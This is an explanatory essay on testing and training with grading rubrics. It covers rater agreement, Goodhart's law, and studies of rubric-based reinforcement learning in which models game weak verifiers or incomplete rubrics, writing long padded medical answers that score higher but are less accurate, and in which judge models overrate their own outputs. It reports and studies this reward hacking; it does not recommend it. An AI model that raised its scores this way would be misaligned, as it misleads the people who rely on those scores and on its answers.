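An agreement rate counts every error equally. Suppose a rubric agrees with the manager's judgement on 95 reports out of 100, and the hospital gains one point from each agreement. The rubric passes the other five reports despite their wrong figures, and each one leads the board to close a clinic, which loses the hospital 100 points. The hospital has a net loss of 405 points. With a second rubric that agrees on only 80 reports, but whose 20 errors lose one point each, the hospital has a net gain of 60 points.

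When each error does 100 times as much harm as an agreement does good, the rubric has to agree more than 99 per cent of the time to do more good than harm. Detecting such errors also takes more cases than estimating the overall agreement rate. If one report in 100 contains a disastrous error, a random sample of 100 reports has a 37 per cent chance of including no such report. It is usually better to collect dangerous cases deliberately and report their results separately.

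People do not necessarily agree more when the stakes are higher. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the HealthBench cases into seven groups, and physicians disagreed in 25.8 per cent of the cases about emergency referrals, the second-highest rate of any group. If a grader and a physician disagree about whether a patient should go to hospital, the agreement rate cannot show which of them made the dangerous mistake.

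### Whether the raters set the right standard

Raters may not be the stakeholders. In HealthBench, physicians judge answers on behalf of the people who would receive them. Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's makers attribute some of the disagreement to differences in physicians' risk tolerance and communication style. Medical training gives physicians no special authority to decide how much risk a patient should accept.

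Raters may also judge too quickly. If the hospital manager chooses on a busy Monday, her choice will count against a rubric that gives points for disclosure, although the same rubric would pass if she chose on a free afternoon. So the preferences the test measures depend partly on the conditions under which people judge. But more time doesn't remove all disagreement. *GDPval*'s professionals spent an average of over an hour on each comparison and still agreed only about 71 per cent of the time.

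Presentation can influence even careful raters. In *GDPval*, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for its formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did so for accuracy and following instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work, including how each page looked, it stopped producing the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

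This shows that one verdict can combine accuracy with presentation. It does not show that appearance fooled the experts, because a PDF full of black squares is worse to use and the new instructions also told GPT-5 to check for correctness. A rubric that agrees with such verdicts may be rewarding the same polish, and evaluators can't tell how much from the agreement rate alone. They can check for some shared biases. Wei and colleagues tested whether longer image descriptions earned higher rubric scores and found no clear relationship for one model and a weak correlation, 0.17, for another.

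### Why agreement is still good evidence

Despite these limits, comparing a rubric's scores with human judgements can expose faults in the rubric. A rater who has never seen the criteria can prefer a response that scores badly on them, whereas two rubrics that use the same verifier may agree because they share its errors. People can also recognise a good report without being able to list what makes it good, so their judgements may reveal an omission that questioning them would not.

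*CoVal*'s results are stronger evidence than a 60 per cent win rate suggests, because the newcomers' choices and the effect of the score gap are both what one would expect if the criteria captured something people want.

Noisy raters are also less of a problem when a test compares two rubrics. Their inconsistency lowers both win rates and shrinks the difference between them, but the rubric that matches the crowd more often should still score higher. If raters pick the crowd's favourite 65 per cent of the time, a rubric that matches the crowd on ten more pairs out of 100 gains only three points in its win rate. A small difference in win rates can therefore reflect a large improvement, though the test needs enough ratings to detect it.

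### What a good test includes

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a good design for testing single criteria. Three senior physicians who had not worked on the rubrics judged every criterion for 159 responses, without seeing each other's decisions or the automated grader's. The researchers then compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled the criteria on which those two disagreed. This gives a much clearer idea of how well a competent person does on the same task.

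However, its acceptance rule makes it easier for a poor grader to pass in a smaller study. One way to pass was for the 95 per cent confidence interval around the grader's macro F1 to include the physicians' average, and smaller samples have wider intervals. A stricter rule would set in advance how far below the physicians the grader may fall and require the whole interval to stay above that limit.

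To test whether a rubric matches stakeholders' preferences, an evaluator should also:

- ask the stakeholders themselves, or explain why somebody else can judge for them
- give them time to examine each output, and hide the rubric, the scores and the name of the system
- use outputs that played no part in writing the rubric and that nobody has rewritten to satisfy it
- include close pairs as well as easy ones, and report how results change with the score gap
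- collect several judgements of each output, repeat some of them later, and report how often people agree with each other and with themselves
- let people call two outputs equally good, or mark more than one answer as defensible
- compare the rubric with crude rules, such as preferring the longer report
- include enough high-stakes cases to find serious errors, and report what those errors would cost
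- report results separately for each group of stakeholders

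## How scores can rise while quality falls

The last of the six premises is that agreement found in tests will persist in use. Suppose the hospital finds that its rubric and the manager usually agree on 200 ordinary reports. The developer then trains the agent to earn a higher score, or has it write many reports and deliver the one that scores best. The manager now receives the reports that the rubric scores highest, including any it overrates, and these are no longer typical of what the agent wrote before.

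### Ten units of effort

Suppose the agent has ten units of effort to divide between coverage, c, and accuracy, a. The rubric lists coverage but omits accuracy, so the score is simply c. The manager wants both, and each extra unit of either is worth a little less to her than the one before:

true value = √c + √a, where c + a = 10

| Coverage (c) | Accuracy (a) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
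| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The score and the true value both rise from c = 2 to c = 5. By c = 10 the score has doubled again, but the true value has dropped to 3.16, well below its level at c = 2.

An agreement test can miss this. The rubric puts every pair of reports in the right order when both have c up to 5, and in the wrong order when both have c above 5. If the untrained agent writes only reports with c up to 5, an evaluator will find 100 per cent agreement. Training can then move the agent into the range above 5, where agreement is zero, even if the rubric and the manager's preferences stay the same.

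Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" (2020). Their model assumes that:

- the person cares about several attributes of the outcome, and more of any of them is always better for her
- resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another
- the proxy goes up with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one
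- the agent goes on raising the proxy for as long as it can.

If this process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, as accuracy does in the example. Optimising the proxy will eventually push the true value below any given level if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and if, for every level, the set of feasible outcomes at least that good is closed and bounded. The second condition roughly means that gains on some attributes cannot make up for unlimited losses on another. If the manager valued c + a instead, every split would be worth 10 and the omission would do her no harm.

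In the example, the damage stops at 3.16 because accuracy cannot go below zero, but a real report can be worse than useless if it leads the board to close the wrong clinic. However, the theorem does not establish how soon the damage occurs. A developer who stops training at c = 4 still has a better agent, even though the rubric is incomplete.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four types in "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" (2018):

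- Regressional: a score is part quality and part error, so the highest scores tend to contain lucky errors.
- Extremal: the score tracks quality over the usual range but not outside it, as with coverage above five units.
- Causal: score and quality go together only because something else produces both, as with the tables that careful workers tend to include.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims learns how the measure works and acts on it, as a ward head might by exaggerating a rating.

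The regressional type is the mildest. Suppose quality and error vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, and the agent delivers the best-scoring of eight reports. That report will score about ten points above average, with about five of those points coming from higher quality and the rest from error. Quality still improves, though by half as much as the score, whereas with the other types it can fall.

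In reinforcement learning, raising a score while moving away from what it should measure is usually called reward hacking. A model can do this without intending to, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned a high score.

### When the verifier is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways that scores can rise while quality falls. The verifier may give credit for criteria that a response does not meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important.

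To study the first, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) was not used in training but graded the trained model's responses every 25 steps. Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both subjects, while the weak one agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science.

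At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

| Subject | Weak verifier, from first check to last | Strong verifier, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The pattern in medicine was much the same when they trained models two and four times as large with the weak verifier.

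The weak verifier's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, but the panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, which used neither verifier, the model rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then fell to 0.277, while the model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316. So the weak verifier's errors mostly wasted the later part of training, and the model still ended with higher panel and HealthBench scores than it started with.

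The exploitation rate can rise even if the verifier makes no more mistakes than before, because once a model has met most of the criteria within its reach, a larger share of its new credits will be mistakes. The widening gap between the verifier's score and the panel's is firmer evidence. It is also unclear whether the strong verifier or the panel was wrong in the remaining 15 to 21 per cent of the strong verifier's cases. On a separate set of answers that human experts had graded, the strong verifier and the panel's unanimous verdict each had a macro F1 of about 80 in both subjects. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

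Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36 per cent, the criterion asked for several things and the verifier gave credit when the response met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the verifier treated something as stated when the response had not stated it. In the other 29 per cent, it accepted a related point, or the general topic, in place of the specific one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. This suggests that splitting criteria so that each asks for one explicit thing would help with any verifier, as long as the parts share the original criterion's points.

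Because the panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how much less likely the same model would be to write them without it. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. The gap tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and under the weak verifier it stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's score peaked. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it measures only how closely the model follows the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

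Real verifiers have many faults at once, which makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding known faults. One judge scored each response normally, while another gave a bonus for a feature unrelated to quality. In six of the eight combinations of task and fault they tried, the total reward kept climbing while the normal score stalled or fell. Training without an added fault raised one model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with one of the faults lowered it to 36.1. The failures began between step 68 and step 478, so a short trial run could have missed them.

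### Judges that overrate their own outputs

A verifier can also distort scores when no model is trained on them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often each model, acting as the judge, passed outputs on criteria they had failed. A judge that wrongly passes 15 per cent of its own failures and 10 per cent of those by unrelated models has a ratio of 1.5, and any ratio above 1 indicates self-preference bias.

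The study began with criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a test that code must pass, so the right verdict was not in dispute. On the coding tests, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, but 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio describes only how its few mistakes were divided. The bias was weaker on the instruction-following tests, where all but one judge had a ratio above 1 but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

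A program cannot check verdicts on HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 overestimated its own score by four to five points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model by nearly 11. A difference of that size could change how models rank. The two Llama models did not show this bias, and passed their own failures less often than they passed other models' failures.

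If the hospital's agent and its verifier are the same model, the manager should distrust a narrow lead by the agent over a rival. Taking a majority vote among judges from several model families reduced this self-preference bias but did not eliminate it.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The verifier in the ten-unit example made no mistakes. It measured coverage perfectly, and the true value still fell.

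Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same problem in the medical model they had trained with the strong verifier. The three panel judges compared its responses with those of the base model, the version before training. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubrics.

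| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers then classified 12,956 criteria by what they asked for. Criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried about 90 per cent of the weight. Those for avoiding faults carried less than 9 per cent, including under 4 per cent for checking that the response's claims were true. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

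Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong. A model that earns points for including things will include more of them, and some will be false. In their data, responses that satisfied more of the "contain this" criteria made more claims, and the proportion that were false hardly changed, so a patient reading one of these longer answers would see more false claims.

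This is good evidence that a model can score higher on a correctly applied rubric while getting worse by another reasonable standard. It is weaker evidence about what people would prefer, because every judge was a model. Although the judging was described as "rubric-free", the instructions listed five qualities, two of which (conciseness and relevance) count against padding, and told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors. A doctor who wanted a thorough answer might have preferred the trained model's answers more often, but the lower rating for factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

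The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Their explanation is also correlational. To test it, they would have to rebalance the rubrics and train again, which they name as a next step.

A further comparison, on HealthBench's prompts, supports the explanation less than it seems to. The trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the base model's, which Mahmoud and colleagues call consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubric, where avoiding faults gets 22.5 per cent of the weight. But the same trained model wrote these answers, and the judges never saw HealthBench's criteria, so the milder decline is more likely due to the difference in prompts.

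### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and attributes much of it to adding up the points. Under a weighted sum, a response that misses the one crucial decision can make up the lost points with minor advice.

In the paper's main experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics and then scored on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage was scored on the criteria written for each question. Appropriateness was scored on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried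 in a long text.

The researchers then changed how the criteria counted and trained the model again.

| How the criteria counted in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| One by one, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| One by one, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same wording, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same wording, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
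| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

To build a protocol-level rubric, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of the task, then rewrites each group as a single requirement. A requirement earns its points only if every part of it is met. Each requirement also has a failure clause, which names something that cancels the points, such as delaying urgent care.

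The ten-unit example shows why this can help. Suppose the rubric did include accuracy, and the score were a weighted sum of c and a. The agent would do best by putting all ten units into whichever criterion had the larger weight, and with equal weights every split would score the same. A score equal to the smaller of c and a is highest at c = 5, which is also best for the manager. The weighted sum fails because the criteria interact, as in the earlier problem, and training makes this worse by pushing the agent toward the cases where the sum goes wrong.

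Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the scores causes some of the loss. But even the best version remained 17 points below the untrained model. Missing criteria could explain much of the rest, and the failure clauses were added because no criterion penalised burying the decision. The same rubric can omit a criterion and also combine the others badly.

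The reversal also depends on the subject. In creative and practical writing, two model judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. In science, leaving out ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in about 99 per cent of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in about 90 per cent. A finding based on a single model judge could therefore be reversed by using a different one.

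### What the remedies fix

Researchers have tested several remedies, but with different models and measures, so the sizes of the effects below are not comparable with one another.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Verifier error | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger verifier | Overall rating in medicine fell by about 1 point instead of 2.3 | Reduces it | No help |
| Rubric Dropout | Stronger judge's score up 2.0 points in medicine, 7.0 in science | Reduces it | No help |
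| Criteria for what to avoid | Removing failure clauses cost 2.3 points of appropriateness | No help | Helps with faults the author foresees |
| Protocol-level rubric | Appropriateness 36.8 instead of 26.0 | Not its purpose | Helps in part, through failure clauses |
| Rubric revised before training | Picked the better response 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best rival | Helps where criteria were vague | Helps |
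| Rubric revised during training | Just over 2 points on held-out tasks | No help | Helps |

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave a random share of the criteria, typically 30 to 50 per cent, out of the reward at each training step. A response that exploits one badly checked criterion then gains from it only some of the time. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each copy has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time. A second version of the method therefore drops near-duplicates together, which brought a further gain of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

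Without dropout, a stronger judge's score for their medical model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found the same rise and fall in 2023 with learned reward models. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16 points from its peak with dropout and 22 without it. In medicine, the peak was similar with half the criteria dropped, at 31.5 per cent, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge might do about as well by skipping dropout and stopping training at the peak. Dropout also cannot supply criteria that nobody wrote. Nearly all the settings were run only once.

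Criteria for what to avoid address omission more directly, but the evidence for them is weak. The 2.3-point difference in the table is no larger than the variation between training runs. Someone also has to foresee each fault. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers many faults at once, but only a verifier that can recognise false statements can apply it, so it may replace an omission with a verifier error. Pombal and colleagues also found that criteria with negative points were more prone to self-preference bias than those with positive points.

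Revising a rubric makes it less dependent on its author's foresight. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this before training starts. The same language model looks for responses that meet every criterion but do the task badly, confirms that the defect is real, and revises the rubric to catch it. This cycle runs for up to seven rounds. It can find only defects that the model can produce and recognise, and training may bring out others.

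Rezaei and colleagues update the rubric from comparisons during training, which can address faults as they emerge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a person who can keep revising an incomplete proxy may end up better off than one who sets it permanently at the start. In both rubric-revising methods, though, models determine what counts as a fault, and they may miss what matters to a particular stakeholder.

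The hospital can check for that by hiding the scores and giving the manager pairs of reports, one from before training and one from after, with enough time to trace the figures. If she starts to prefer the older reports while the scores are still rising, the developer should stop training and ask her what the newer ones lack.
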